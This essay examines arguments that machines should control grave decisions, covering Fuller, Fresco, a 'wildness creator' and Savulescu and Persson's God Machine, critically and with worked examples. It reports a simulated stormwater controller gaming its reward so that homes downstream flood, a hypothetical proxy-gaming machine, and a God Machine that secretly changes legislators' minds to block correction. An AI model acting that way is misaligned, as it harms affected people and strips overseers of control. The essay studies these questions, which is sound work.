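# Arguments that handing decisions to machines would reduce human harm to the environment and to people

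## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Some writers on technology and ethics have argued that people run the world too badly to go on running it alone. They say people damage the planet and one another because they are biased, self-interested and politically deadlocked, and that a machine without these failings would decide more efficiently and responsibly. They conclude that machines should control at least some decisions with grave consequences. The idea is older than today's artificial intelligence (AI) and overlaps with technocracy, rule by technical experts, or by the systems they build, instead of elected politicians.

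The argument has three main versions. The designer Buckminster Fuller and the futurist Jacque Fresco put forward the administrator view, that computers should manage shared resources and settle disputes for people. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a God Machine, a computer that stops people from deciding to commit gravely wrong acts and otherwise does not interfere. The successor view, which the philosopher Eric Dietrich and the scientist James Lovelock reached through different arguments, is that morally or intellectually better machines should, or will, take over from humanity.

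These versions differ a good deal in how much they would have people give up, but roughly the same reasoning lies under all of them:

1. People cause grave and avoidable harm to the environment and to each other.
2. The causes lie in how people decide: they are ignorant or inconsistent, they favour themselves, they look only a short way ahead, and they fail to cooperate.
3. Machines would decide the same matters with less harm.
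4. Control should go to whoever does least harm.
5. So control should go to machines.

The conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4 alone. Steps 1 and 2 serve only to make step 3 believable. If the harm were slight or unavoidable, machines could not do much better than humans have, and if human decisions did not cause it, changing who decides would not reduce it. A critic can therefore accept steps 1 and 2 and still reject the conclusion.

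### The harm people do

Step 1 is the easiest to check. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026), an annual update by an international group of researchers, reports that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C above its 1850–1900 level by 2025, and that this warming is growing by about 0.27 °C a decade. The journal's notice of the findings, Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), projects that human-caused warming will pass 1.5 °C in about four years. WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (World Meteorological Organization, 2026) puts measured warming for the year at about 1.43 °C, a figure that includes natural variation as well as human-caused warming.

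More than a quarter of the species that biologists have assessed are at risk of extinction. In July 2026, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) had more than 49,500 threatened species on its Red List, out of 175,909 assessed, according to ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500 las* (2026). Its next update raised the number to 50,633, according to N1's *Bili su na rubu izumiranja, a danas ih je triput više*. The number can rise because more species have been assessed as well as because more are in danger. Some threats have little to do with anyone's decisions, such as the viral disease that is wiping out wild pigs across Indonesia. Others come from human activity. Pollution and water extraction, particularly by farms, are the chief threat to freshwater molluscs, 44 per cent of which are at risk, according to an IUCN review described in The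 Straits Times' *Sei whales rebound, swine fever ravages Indonesian pigs*.

People also kill each other in large numbers, by accident and on purpose. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) release, PAHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). About 92 per cent of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). Organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), up from 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Of those killed in 2025, about 153,600 died in conflicts that involved at least one state, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

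The argument also claims that this grave harm is avoidable. The best evidence is that people have sometimes avoided it. The world's rate of road deaths fell by 21 per cent between 2011 and 2025, while more than a billion extra motor vehicles came onto the roads. Ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021. PAHO also records a 36 per cent drop in WHO's European region and a 17 per cent rise in its African region, and it is hard to believe that Europeans' driving skill improved enough to explain the difference.

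The approach that WHO recommends assumes that drivers will always make mistakes. It changes roads, vehicles and speed limits so that people survive the crashes those mistakes cause. Anyone who argues that machines should decide because people decide badly has to address this alternative, and has to say whether the machines are supposed to outdo people in the average country or people in the ten countries that halved their road deaths.

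### A fishery with ten boats

Of the causes in step 2, the failure to cooperate matters most for the environment. Suppose ten boats share a stock of fish, and each skipper can stop at an agreed share or take one tonne more. Each extra tonne removes breeding fish, which leaves two tonnes fewer to catch next year. The ten boats share that loss equally, at 0.2 tonnes each, so a skipper who takes the extra tonne comes out 0.8 tonnes ahead, whatever the others do. But if all ten take it, each gains one tonne this year and loses two next year.

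More generally, take *n* boats and a loss of *L* tonnes for every extra tonne landed. A single boat gains from overfishing whenever *L* is less than *n*, but the fleet as a whole loses whenever *L* is greater than 1. With ten boats, both are true for any *L* between 1 and 10. Economists call a stock like this a common-pool resource, meaning one that many can use and that each user depletes for the rest. The atmosphere works in much the same way, with countries in place of boats.

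The skippers in the example can know every number, reason correctly, and still overfish. A computer on each boat, built to maximise that boat's catch, would arrive at the same 0.8 tonnes and overfish too, perhaps faster. A limit that binds every boat would prevent this, and a machine might set and enforce one.

People might do so too. Commercial whaling devastated the sei whale, one of the largest whales, until governments protected it and hunting stopped across most of its range in the 1970s. The IUCN estimates that the population has since grown from around 15,000 adults to around 45,000, according to Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. The numbers are rough because the whales keep to deep offshore water. Both sides can cite this case, because people did cooperate, but so late that the species may still be 50 to 70 per cent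 below its 1956 level.

Step 2 groups together causes that call for different remedies. A driver who misjudges a bend would welcome a correction, so a warning may be enough. The skippers need a rule that binds them all. Step 2 also covers deliberate killing. Uppsala University recorded about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, more than five times as many as the year before, mainly because a paramilitary force massacred civilians after taking the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Better information would not have stopped the killers, and a machine could have done so only if it had power over them.

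### Capability and aims

Whether machines would do less harm depends first on their objectives, the goals or quantities that designers build or train them to advance. Designers can rarely write down everything people want, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as tonnes of carbon dioxide for a healthy climate.

A proxy can improve without a matching improvement in what it stands for. If the number of species on the Red List is the proxy for the state of nature, a machine told to lower that number could save species, or it could prevent any more from being assessed. (In July 2026 more than 20,000 species were in the category for those with too little data to judge.) Even a genuine improvement in a proxy can leave out most of what people care about. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, moved from "endangered" to "near threatened" in the July 2026 update after its population recovered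 from about 300 to between 2,000 and 3,000. ABC Color notes that it still lives in only 0.04 per cent of its historical range. A machine that went by the category would count this as a success and might direct its efforts elsewhere.

A machine is aligned when it pursues what people want on reflection, and misaligned when it does not. This definition is incomplete until it specifies which people. A system that does exactly what a fishing company wants is aligned with the company, but it may be badly misaligned with the town that depends on the same fish and with the people who will want to fish there in forty years.

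Step 3 claims both that machines are more capable than people, meaning better at achieving whatever their objective is, and that they aim at the right things. It needs both claims, but either can be true without the other. If the aim is wrong, a more capable decision-maker is more dangerous. Hunting of the sei whale, for example, peaked between the 1950s and the 1970s because new technology had made offshore whaling more efficient, according to Down To Earth. The whalers' aim had stayed the same, but they had become more capable, and the whales were worse off.

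So much of the evidence people offer for step 3 supports only half of it. A program that forecasts fish stocks better than any biologist is more capable, but a ministry could use it to protect the stock or a fleet could use it to find the last of the fish. Defenders often add that machines have no greed, no family to favour and no election to win. That may be true, and it would remove some bad aims, but somebody would still have to choose a good aim and manage to build it in.

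Step 4 is also questionable because it treats harm as the only thing that counts. In daily life, most people also value consent and accountability, and accept some extra harm for the sake of both. For example, a financial adviser has no right to take over a client's account without permission, even if the adviser would lose less of the client's money than the client does. How much extra harm is acceptable is debatable, but the case for putting harm first is far stronger for decisions on the scale of a war than for a savings account.

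"Least harm" also assumes that someone can add up harms of different kinds. Forster attributes the present rate of warming partly to record greenhouse gas emissions and partly to a weakening of the cooling effect of aerosols. Aerosols are fine particles, many of them from burning fuel, that pollute the air but also reflect sunlight, so cleaner air can mean a warmer planet. A machine instructed to minimise harm would need a rule for how much lung disease to accept in exchange for avoiding a fraction of a degree of warming. Setting that rule requires a value judgement that no measurement can supply, so whoever sets it makes the most important decision.

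A defender can weaken step 4 to say that doing less harm is one strong reason among others for holding control. The conclusion then becomes that machines should control some decisions, to some degree, where the harm at stake is large and the other considerations are minor. This narrower conclusion is much easier to defend.

### Four grades of delegation

"To some degree" needs spelling out. Delegation here means letting a machine's output settle what is done, as opposed to having it advise a person who decides. Between the two there is a scale, and a machine that works out catch limits for a fisheries ministry could sit at any of four points on it:

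- Advice: the machine recommends a limit, and an official sets one.
- Approval: the machine prepares the order and issues it once an official has agreed.
- Veto: the order takes effect after, say, 48 hours unless an official stops it.
- No veto: the order takes effect, and no official can stop it.

A machine that only advises has not, strictly speaking, been delegated a decision. Approval can turn into delegation without any change in the rules if the official signs whatever the machine proposes. Oversight is people's ability to see, correct and stop what a machine does, and it shrinks at each step down the list.

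A good record at one grade is weak evidence about the next, because it reflects the work of both the machine and the officials who check it. Suppose a machine prepares 1,000 fishing limits in a year, 20 of which would ruin a fishery, and the officials who must approve them catch 18. The ministry would record two disasters in a thousand, and a minister might reasonably call the system safe. Without the officials, the same machine would cause 20. A trial can also make the machine look less useful than it is, if the officials reject sound limits and replace them with worse ones.

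Moving from approval to veto changes what happens when an official does nothing, even though the same officials see the same orders. If an order arrives while the official is on leave, it goes out to the fleet, whereas an approval system would have held it until the official returned. Dropping the veto raises a different problem. Officials may leave a veto unused for ten years because the machine was right every time, or because they had stopped checking the orders, and nobody can tell which from the absence of vetoes alone.

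In late 2026, people mostly delegate narrow decisions to AI. The software in self-driving cars steers and brakes without waiting for anyone's approval, and PAHO lists autonomous vehicles among the new forms of transport that bring planners both challenges and opportunities. Banks let software refuse suspicious card payments, though the customer can usually call to have the payment put through, and online platforms let software take down posts. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, mostly advise. With the right tools they can also act as agents, and their users then decide how much to approve beforehand. These decisions are all much narrower than setting a nation's catch limits, let alone settling a war.

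## The case for letting computers manage resources and settle political disputes

Buckminster Fuller, the American designer who made the geodesic dome famous, would have considered computer control of a nation's catch limits a modest start. In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969), he compared the planet to a craft with too many pilots. The Russians had one set of flying controls and the Americans had the other, while France ran the starboard engines, China ran the port engines and the United Nations looked after the passengers. Fuller wrote that the craft was going faster and faster but getting nowhere.

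On the last page of the book, he writes that this deadlock "will be resolved by the computer." He argues that all politicians can yield to a computer, although none can risk yielding to an adversary. Airline passengers already trust computers in a similar way when they sit calmly through a landing in fog at night.

Fuller proposed a computer that would be both competent and neutral. It needs skill to land the plane, but skill alone would not make politicians yield to it. If the Soviet Union had employed the best economic planners in the world, an American president who adopted their plan would still have handed Moscow a victory, and would have had good reason to suspect that the plan favoured Moscow. A computer that belongs to neither side removes both reasons for refusing. Two governments could also toss a coin for a disputed island without either submitting to the other, but the result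 would not depend on who lives there.

A neutral computer is hard to make because somebody has to build it, choose its data and write its program. The Soviet government was unlikely to accept decisions from a machine built in Illinois, where Fuller was a professor. The United States and the Soviet Union could have built one together, but they would first have had to agree on its goals.

The passengers in Fuller's comparison are all going to the same city, and the landing system only has to get them down safely. They also know that thousands of planes have landed in fog before theirs. But the governments of 1969 disagreed about goals, including who should own the factories and who should hold power, and no computer had ever managed a world economy.

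Fuller believed that either all of humanity would succeed or none of it would, and that engineers could bring about that success by getting more out of each pound of material. He compared fossil fuels to a car battery, useful for starting the engine, and said people should then live on energy from the sun, wind and tides. If everyone had a high standard of living, he thought, nobody would need to defeat anybody else.

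This works well for the crash itself. Neither superpower wanted a nuclear war, and a neutral machine might have helped them avoid one. It works less well for what comes after the landing. The ten skippers in the fishery all want the stock to survive, so they might let a computer set the total catch, but they would still disagree about how to divide it.

### Designers at the helm

In *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth*, the historian Anker (2007) traces much of Fuller's confidence in good management to the navy. Fuller took a ten-week officers' course in 1918 and admired naval order and leadership for the rest of his life. He later drew on the technocratic ideas of the 1930s. Anker accuses him of imagining an elitist world without politics, in which designers would steer the planet out of its environmental crises.

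There is plenty of evidence for the charge. Fuller told architecture students that politics would be obsolete by 2000 if designers were in charge. He told opponents of the Vietnam War to give up mere political agitation and join the "design revolution". The *Operating Manual* ends with a call to planners, architects and engineers to take the initiative.

Fuller also devised the World Game, in which each group of students traced the history of a resource such as oil, worked out how different inventions might change its future, and put the results on a large world map. He hoped pressure from the players would gradually force politicians to adopt the programmes the computer recommended.

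Anker acknowledges that other historians have found a message about democratic participation in the game. They have a point, because Fuller relied on persuasion rather than force. But the students learned to look at the world as its captains, and the people whose oil and grain they moved around the map had no say.

Anker overstates how much Fuller meant to hand over. He writes that Fuller's computer would ultimately replace human capacity, but he quotes Fuller as saying that it would displace man "as a specialist". Elsewhere in the same book, Fuller insists that only humans can foresee what the automated machinery should do next. He would still leave the designers in charge, but he proposes to give everyone who loses a job to automation a lifelong fellowship for research, or just for thinking.

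### Fresco's lifts and sensors

*Designing the Future* (Fresco, 2007) sets out a more detailed plan. The goal of Jacque Fresco's organisation, the Venus Project, is what he called a resource-based economy, in which nobody uses money and all the world's resources belong to everyone.

Fresco contrasts cars with lifts. By his count, car crashes killed 43,200 people in the United States in 2005, whereas lifts in separate shafts cannot collide, however careless their passengers are. He exaggerates, though, when he says that lifts carry millions of people a day without a single mishap. He blames car crashes on the engineers who made collisions possible, while most people blame the drivers. He doubts that speed limits help much and would replace most driving with automated trains, monorails and vehicles fitted with sensors.

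WHO reasons about roads in much the same way. But the lift is a better argument for engineering than for handing decisions to machines, because it makes hardly any decisions. It is safe because people built it to run in a shaft. To give every car a similarly enclosed route, people would have to decide which houses to demolish and who should pay.

Fresco wants to manage the whole economy on this principle. Sensors in farmland would monitor the water table, pests, plant diseases and soil nutrients, and computers would manage the crops accordingly. When people ordered goods, an inventory system would set how much the factories made and arrange delivery. He compares the result to the human body, which fights an infection in a toe without its cells having to confer first. People would play less and less of a role in decisions, which Fresco thinks is good because machines would supply information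 instead of opinions.

He expects most political questions to become technical ones because he thinks most politics comes from scarcity. He argues that nobody guards a resource that everyone has in abundance, and that people who can take what they need for free have no reason to steal. He says laws are by-products of insufficiency. He is partly right, since many quarrels over a shortage do end when the shortage ends. But some conflicts would remain, because automation can't put every house on the same lakeshore or let a river run free while also filling a reservoir.

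Fresco argues that people who fear a takeover by machines have it backwards. He points out that humans dropped the bombs and ran the death camps, and that no machine has ever planned to hurt anyone, though in 2007 machines had had few chances to. He says the danger lies in misuse, because humans program machines and direct their use. This is reassuring only as long as people keep directing them, and a few chapters later he looks forward to a society in which people do so less and less.

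Fresco leaves people one job, which in his account of automated construction is to select "the desired ends". When he turns to government, he proposes that the culture serve the well-being of all people and the protection of the environment, and says that the answers then become readily available. But these two ends can conflict, as when irrigation that feeds a city dries out a marsh. Early in the book, Fresco warns that forcing a predetermined set of values on other people will cause bad feelings. A computer that put either the city or the marsh first would be forcing values on the people who disagreed.

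### A machine that counters human influence

Fuller and Fresco wanted computers to look after people. In *Designing Autonomy* (2017), the landscape architect Cantrell, the historian Martin and the ecologist Ellis imagined a computer that would protect the rest of nature from people. They started from the paradox that keeping a place wild takes more and more human work, such as sowing seed and killing invasive species, all of which leaves a human mark.

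According to Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence*, the ecologist Ellis told a journalist that even well-meaning people tend to over-curate natural places until everything conforms to what their culture finds important. Like Fuller's politicians, these people are partial, in this case to a certain idea of nature.

Their solution was a "wildness creator", a learning system connected to equipment that can sense and change a landscape. *Designing Autonomy* (2017), a discussion of the paper on the scholarly blog Inhabiting the Anthropocene, quotes the system's purpose as "enhancing nonhuman influences while countering all forms of human influence". The system would try something, observe the effect, and keep whatever worked best. It might block out artificial light and noise, divert water, clear away litter or send drones to cull invasive species. Ellis hoped it would also find methods people had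 never thought of, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo found moves no human would have made.

Parts of such a system already exist. Australian scientists have built underwater robots that recognise coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish and kill them by injection. The paper reviews eight semi-automated projects, including a fleet of robots for cleaning up toxic spills, according to Harvard GSD, the design school where Cantrell then taught. Much of the software that conservationists use only gives advice. According to *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation*, EarthRanger, for example, combines data from animal collars, cameras and satellites and alerts human managers, who decide what to do.

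Cantrell and his co-authors did not recommend building a wildness creator. He called the paper partly tongue-in-cheek and said they make the proposal "and immediately pull back". The proposal is still a useful thought experiment because it removes human interests from the administrator's job and leaves the question of what the administrator should aim for.

Eric Higgs, who studies ecology and philosophy at the University of Victoria, objected that the idea leaves out human engagement. He said conservationists have learned from hard experience that they can protect nature only where people are invested in caring for their land or the animals on it. If nobody may enter a forest, few people will defend it when a mining company wants to dig there. Human engagement also mattered for sei whales, which a defender of the idea might cite as a counterexample. The species is still endangered, but its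 numbers have grown since people left it alone. They did so because governments had agreed to protect the whales, and somebody had to care enough to ask for that protection.

The wildness creator's goal is also unclear. A driverless car has a destination and a set of traffic rules, as Inhabiting the Anthropocene points out, but nobody has specified either for a wild landscape. If one species started to crowd out the others, could the machine cull it? Conservation biologists have different goals, including saving rare species, keeping common ones abundant, preserving a particular mix, and getting the most benefit for people. *Rewilding's social–ecological aims* identifies the autonomy of non-human nature as a central goal of rewilding, but that does not settle the question either, because a cull interferes with the spreading species and doing nothing may leave the others to die out.

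In their reply to the paper, *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, Galaz and Mouazen (2017) argued that choosing among such goals depends on values. Laura Martin, a historian who co-wrote the original paper, more or less agrees. She complains that people already present decisions about which species may live in a landscape as purely technical, when they are social and political.

Even a goal that sounds objective can produce strange instructions. In 2019, the artists Tega Brain, Julian Oliver and Bengt Sjölén made a simulated environmental manager whose task was to keep the planet within safe ecological limits. Its proposals included moving Silicon Valley to the lithium mines of Chile, according to Jason Rhys Parry's essay "Decision Trees" in the online magazine *Real Life*. Parry worries that such automation, which people propose as a way around political gridlock, would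 make programmers "de facto ecological sovereigns" who decide which species live or die.

### One reservoir and three users

Parry's worry applies equally to Fuller and Fresco, as a small example shows. Suppose a reservoir can release 100 units of water in a dry year, but the farms around it need 70, the town needs 30, and a wetland downstream needs 36. Together they need 136 units, so they must go short by 36 between them. Sensors measure all of this perfectly, and nobody disputes the figures.

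The operator tells a computer to minimise harm, which it calculates by squaring each user's shortfall, multiplying it by a weight for how much that user matters, and adding up the three results. Squaring makes a shortfall of 20 units count four times as much as a shortfall of 10. If every weight is above zero, the sum is smallest when shortfalls are inversely proportional to the weights, so a town with a weight of 4 goes short by a quarter as much as farms with a weight of 1.

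| Weights (farms, town, wetland) | Farms get | Town gets | Wetland gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 58 | 18 | 24 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 54 | 26 | 20 |
| 1, 4, 4 | 46 | 24 | 30 |
| 1, 4, 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

Each row gives the least harm possible for its weights, but the operator can't use sensor data to decide which row to choose. When the wetland's weight rises from 1 to 4, the farms lose 8 units and the town loses 2. A farmer who loses a crop as a result will want to know who chose that weight. In the last row the wetland has a weight of zero, so it dries out completely while the farms and the town get everything they need.

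The weights are the most visible choice, but someone also decided to square the shortfalls and to accept 70 units as the farms' need, although that number depends on what the farmers grow. Fresco's sensors could detect that a rice field is dry, but not whether rice should be grown there. The program still contains these political choices, but fewer people will notice them there.

### Weights that everyone can read

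A defender of the administrator view can accept all of this and still prefer the computer. The official who runs a reservoir today also weighs farms against wetlands, but usually does not write the weights down, and may change them after a friendly meeting with the farmers' association. Fresco complains that lawmakers give corporations great advantages because they owe corporations their positions. Wetland wildlife cannot gain influence by funding campaigns. If the weights are public and fixed, they are the same for friends and strangers and do not change in election years, and anyone can check the arithmetic afterwards. People might also choose the weights more fairly in a wet year, when nobody is short of water.

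This is the best reply to the objection, and it rightly compares the computer with real government instead of an ideal one. But a clerk could work out every row of the table by hand, so much of the fairness comes from having a published rule. The computer adds speed, and it does not make exceptions for a minister's friends. To secure that second advantage, the government has to treat the computer's output as final, because a minister who can overrule it can still do favours.

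Lobbyists could also try to influence the needs that are reported to the computer. With the weights at 1, 4 and 1, the farms get 54 units. If they claim to need 88 units when they really need 70, they get 64. Eight of the extra 10 units come from the wetland and two from the town. Sensors might expose some of the exaggeration, but the farmers could also plant a thirstier crop and make the claim true.

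Publishing the weights helps less when the machine learns its own methods. *Cultivated Wildness* (Zhang and Cantrell, 2023) describes an experiment at the University of Virginia in which a learning program controlled a simulated stormwater system, modelled on one in the city of Norfolk. The program worked the valves on two ponds, and the researchers rewarded it for preventing flooding overall and for keeping the ponds at a chosen depth. After heavy rain it repeatedly opened and closed the valves, letting out a little water each time. This held the ponds at the chosen depth and kept the total volume of flooding below a threshold, but caused minor floods downstream.

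Zhang and Cantrell, who want designers to treat machines as partners in shaping a landscape rather than instruments of control, welcome this as a strategy that could give designers new ideas. Homeowners whose cellars flooded might not welcome it, and they could have read the program's reward in advance without realising that the program would flood them. This was a simulation, not a measurement of real drains, but it shows that people can know a machine's objective without knowing what the machine will do to them.

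Fixed weights can become outdated. If the town doubles in size or a rare bird settles in the wetland, somebody needs the power to revise them. If revision is easy, the farmers' association will lobby that person, but if it is nearly impossible, bad weights could last for decades. Constitutions have the same problem, and many countries deal with it by making amendments slow but possible.

Someone also has to stop a desperate farmer from opening the sluice at night, which may take more force when more water is at stake. Critics of green authoritarianism, including the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, worry about governments that override freedom to protect the environment. The farms and the town share a government that can hold a vote on the weights and enforce the result. The United States and the Soviet Union had no government above them, and each could work out beforehand which weights would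 hurt it most. A computer might have carried out an agreement between them, but only after they had reached one.

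## The case for a machine that prevents grave wrongs, and the objection from freedom

Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson doubt that people, as they are now, will reach enough such agreements in time. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they put much of the blame on human moral psychology, which they think evolved for a way of life that few people still lead.

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) gives the argument in brief. For most of history, people lived in small, close-knit groups and had tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. They came to care about the people near them and about the near future, a psychology that Savulescu and Persson call myopic. People now live among millions of strangers and have technology that affects the whole planet and the distant future, but their moral dispositions have hardly changed. Savulescu and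 Persson trace climate change to this mismatch, and fear what states or terrorists might do with nuclear and biological weapons. They do not expect new technology to solve these problems for liberal democracies unless citizens also care more about strangers and people not yet born.

The fishery with ten boats shows roughly how much more. A skipper who takes an extra tonne loses 0.2 tonnes as a result, and the other nine skippers lose 1.8 tonnes between them. Suppose he cares 0.45 times as much about a tonne lost by someone else as about a tonne of his own. He then counts the total loss as 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01 tonnes, which is more than the tonne he would gain, so he leaves the fish alone. With a million boats, he would have to mind other people's losses about half as much as his own. Few people care that much about a million strangers, though plenty care that much about nine neighbours.

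A fishery can survive one selfish skipper, but one person misusing a weapon of mass destruction could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, claim that people already have the means to wipe out life on Earth, and that it is easier to do harm than good. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people know how to release a deadly engineered virus, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century. If everyone's character improved enough to halve each person's chance of trying, the chance over a century would still be 39 per cent. A moral improvement large enough to save a fishery might therefore not be enough to prevent the release of the virus.

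Savulescu and Persson want scientists to look for biomedical ways to improve moral dispositions, because they doubt that moral education will be enough. The evidence they had in 2012 was mixed. In one experiment, people who inhaled the hormone oxytocin trusted a partner with noticeably more money than people who inhaled a placebo. In another, people who inhaled it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several if that person was of another race. A drug that strengthens loyalty to one's own group could make moral myopia worse.

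### A machine that reads intentions

The God Machine blocks people's worst acts without trying to improve their character. Savulescu and Persson describe it in a short story in their 2012 paper, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) write that the machine is unlikely to become a reality in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it as a thought experiment to test whether most people's gut reaction against the idea has any rational basis.

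The story takes place in 2050. Scientists have altered the genes of human embryos so that every neuron gives off a signal, and a worldwide network passes these signals to a computer that teaches and develops itself. The computer follows everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds. If a man is about to murder his brother, the machine changes his mind once it is certain that he would otherwise go through with it. He feels a revulsion against killing and thinks it comes from his moral education.

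The machine would not stop the same man from lying to his brother or cheating on his wife. Savulescu and Persson think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so it is justified only when it prevents something worse, such as murder, torture or rape. Moral enhancement has also made most people in the story more altruistic, so the machine rarely has to intervene.

In the story, the machine itself draws the line between grave and lesser wrongs. People disagree about whether it should prevent adultery or cheating in exams, and it decides to block only acts that would have sent someone to prison, so the prisons close. But this rule would preserve the faults of the criminal law. Under the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, people who helped slaves to escape could go to prison for up to six months, so a God Machine of that time would have changed the minds of anyone who meant to help.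 In 2016, Persson and Savulescu counted tax evasion among the lesser wrongs that the machine would allow, although many countries imprison people for it. A short list of atrocities is easier to defend than the prison rule.

A short list, though, leaves out harm to the environment, which is half of the original problem. The God Machine would stop a terrorist with a virus, and it would have stopped the gunmen who massacred civilians in El Fasher, but the planet would go on warming. To protect the environment, the machine would have to block ordinary acts, such as flying to a wedding or landing one more tonne of fish, that do serious harm only when millions of people do them. The claim that it leaves people with nearly all of their freedom would then no longer hold.

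### Staying in a locked room

The British philosopher John Harris is a persistent critic of moral enhancement. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010), he argues that the only reliable ways to make people more moral are old ones, such as upbringing and education, and methods that improve thinking in general. He also argues that being able to do right has no moral worth unless people can also do wrong, a freedom he describes with the phrase "free to fall" from Milton's *Paradise Lost*.

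One answer is to let people choose whether to connect to the machine. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live, and by ignoring his later pleas they respected his considered decision. A man who fears his own temper might likewise choose to have the God Machine restrain him. But criminals are unlikely to volunteer, as Savulescu and Persson admit, so some people would have to be connected against their will. The two philosophers also suggest connecting children and letting them disconnect when they grow up. But if every adult could disconnect, the machine would no longer restrain the people most likely to commit grave wrongs.

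They have another answer for people the machine never has to stop. Imagine a mechanism in a woman's brain that would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. She decides rightly for her own reasons, so the mechanism never runs. She seems to deserve as much praise as anybody else, even though she could not have decided otherwise. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this kind of example to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even when they had no alternative.

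Harris compares her to someone in a room that, unknown to her, is locked. She is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu reply that if she wants to stay, she stays freely. She freely chose not to try the door, and it would be odd if her freedom in staying depended on whether it was locked.

Harris finds this reply unacceptable because he thinks it would also require us to abandon the principle that "ought" implies "can". Many philosophers accept this principle, which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Persson and Savulescu are right that the reply does not require us to abandon it. The woman may have a duty to stay, and she is able to stay, so the principle holds whether or not she is also able to leave.

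Harris (2016) gives better examples in *Moral Blindness*. In one, the authorities cancel a man's passport without telling him, and he never tries to travel. In another, the God Machine replaces a seriously ill patient's hoard of painkillers with sugar pills, so she can no longer end her life if she wants to. In the last, it removes Harris's ability to speak Italian, and he dies without needing it. Harris says all these people have lost something, whether or not they find out.

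He is right about that. The woman in the locked room stays freely, but she is not free to leave. In *Enharrisment* (2016), their last reply of that year, Persson and Savulescu agree that the God Machine undermines freedom, but say that other values, such as well-being, might justify it.

Harris's examples do not refute this claim. People can have good reasons to travel, speak Italian or decide when to die, but nobody has a good reason to torture a child. Suicide is also not on the machine's list of grave wrongs, so the machine would let the patient keep her pills. Harris needs an example of somebody who loses only the power to commit an atrocity and is worse off without it. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, similarly says that critics still have to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than the moral behaviour that people would gain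 by giving it up.

Another drawback of the machine, according to *Objections to the God machine thought experiment*, is that nobody could give well-founded praise, even to themselves, for not committing a terrible act. If a man puts down a knife, he may have mastered his anger, or the machine may have removed it. Frankfurt's case suggests that he deserves praise if he mastered his anger himself, but neither he nor anyone watching would know whether he had.

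### Learning at a victim's expense

Harris also objected that the machine would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that some acts are so horrific that nothing the perpetrator might learn could justify them. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who tells his brother about a couple who abused their small daughter and asks why people should have to know good and evil "when it costs so much".

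They have the better argument here. Most people know that murder is wrong without committing it, and a murderer who learns from the experience has still killed someone. They are also right to reject Harris's comparison of the God Machine with selling oneself into slavery. A slave's owner controls nearly everything the slave does, while the machine would prevent a few acts that are already crimes.

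Still, the God Machine would restrict freedom more than the law does. Its proponents admit that people can break a law if they are willing to risk the punishment, but nobody could disobey the machine. They think the acts it would prevent are horrific enough, and a world without victims of serious crime valuable enough, to justify the loss of freedom. The bioethicist Bronstein, whom *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes in a review of the debate, is less sure, and asks whether moral perfection is worth giving up human autonomy on such a scale.

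The ability to break a law matters most when the law is wrong. People who hid runaway slaves broke the law for good reasons, and their example helped to persuade others that the law should change. The worry that a machine would prevent this kind of lawbreaking is minor if its list contains only murder, torture and rape, but serious if whoever controls the list can add to it.

### An assembly that cannot change its mind

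Harris asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the machine, as people can with officials in a liberal democracy. Persson and Savulescu had not considered this in 2012. In 2016, they proposed regular reviews by an elected assembly. The assembly would decide borderline cases, and could ban a type of act it had allowed if people started to commit it often. But some acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people without their consent, would be permanently banned, and others permanently allowed. If members of the assembly were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would stop them.

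Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, and they give Germany's election of Hitler in 1933 as an example. This is not quite accurate, because his party never won a majority in a free election and the president appointed him chancellor. Still, many people share their worry about what a majority might do. Germany's present constitution forbids any amendment to its principles of human dignity and democratic government, largely because of what happened under Hitler.

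People can still argue about what a permanent list in a constitution means. Suppose a doctor turns off the ventilator of an unconscious patient who will never recover. Courts in many countries do not count this as murder, but the patient is innocent and cannot consent. If the God Machine classified it as killing, doctors would be unable to do it. Members of the assembly might then try to correct the machine, and it might classify their correction as an attempt to legalise murder. It would then make them drop the idea, and they would believe they had changed their own minds. German judges can also misread their constitution, but they have to publish their reasons, and they cannot stop anyone from disagreeing.

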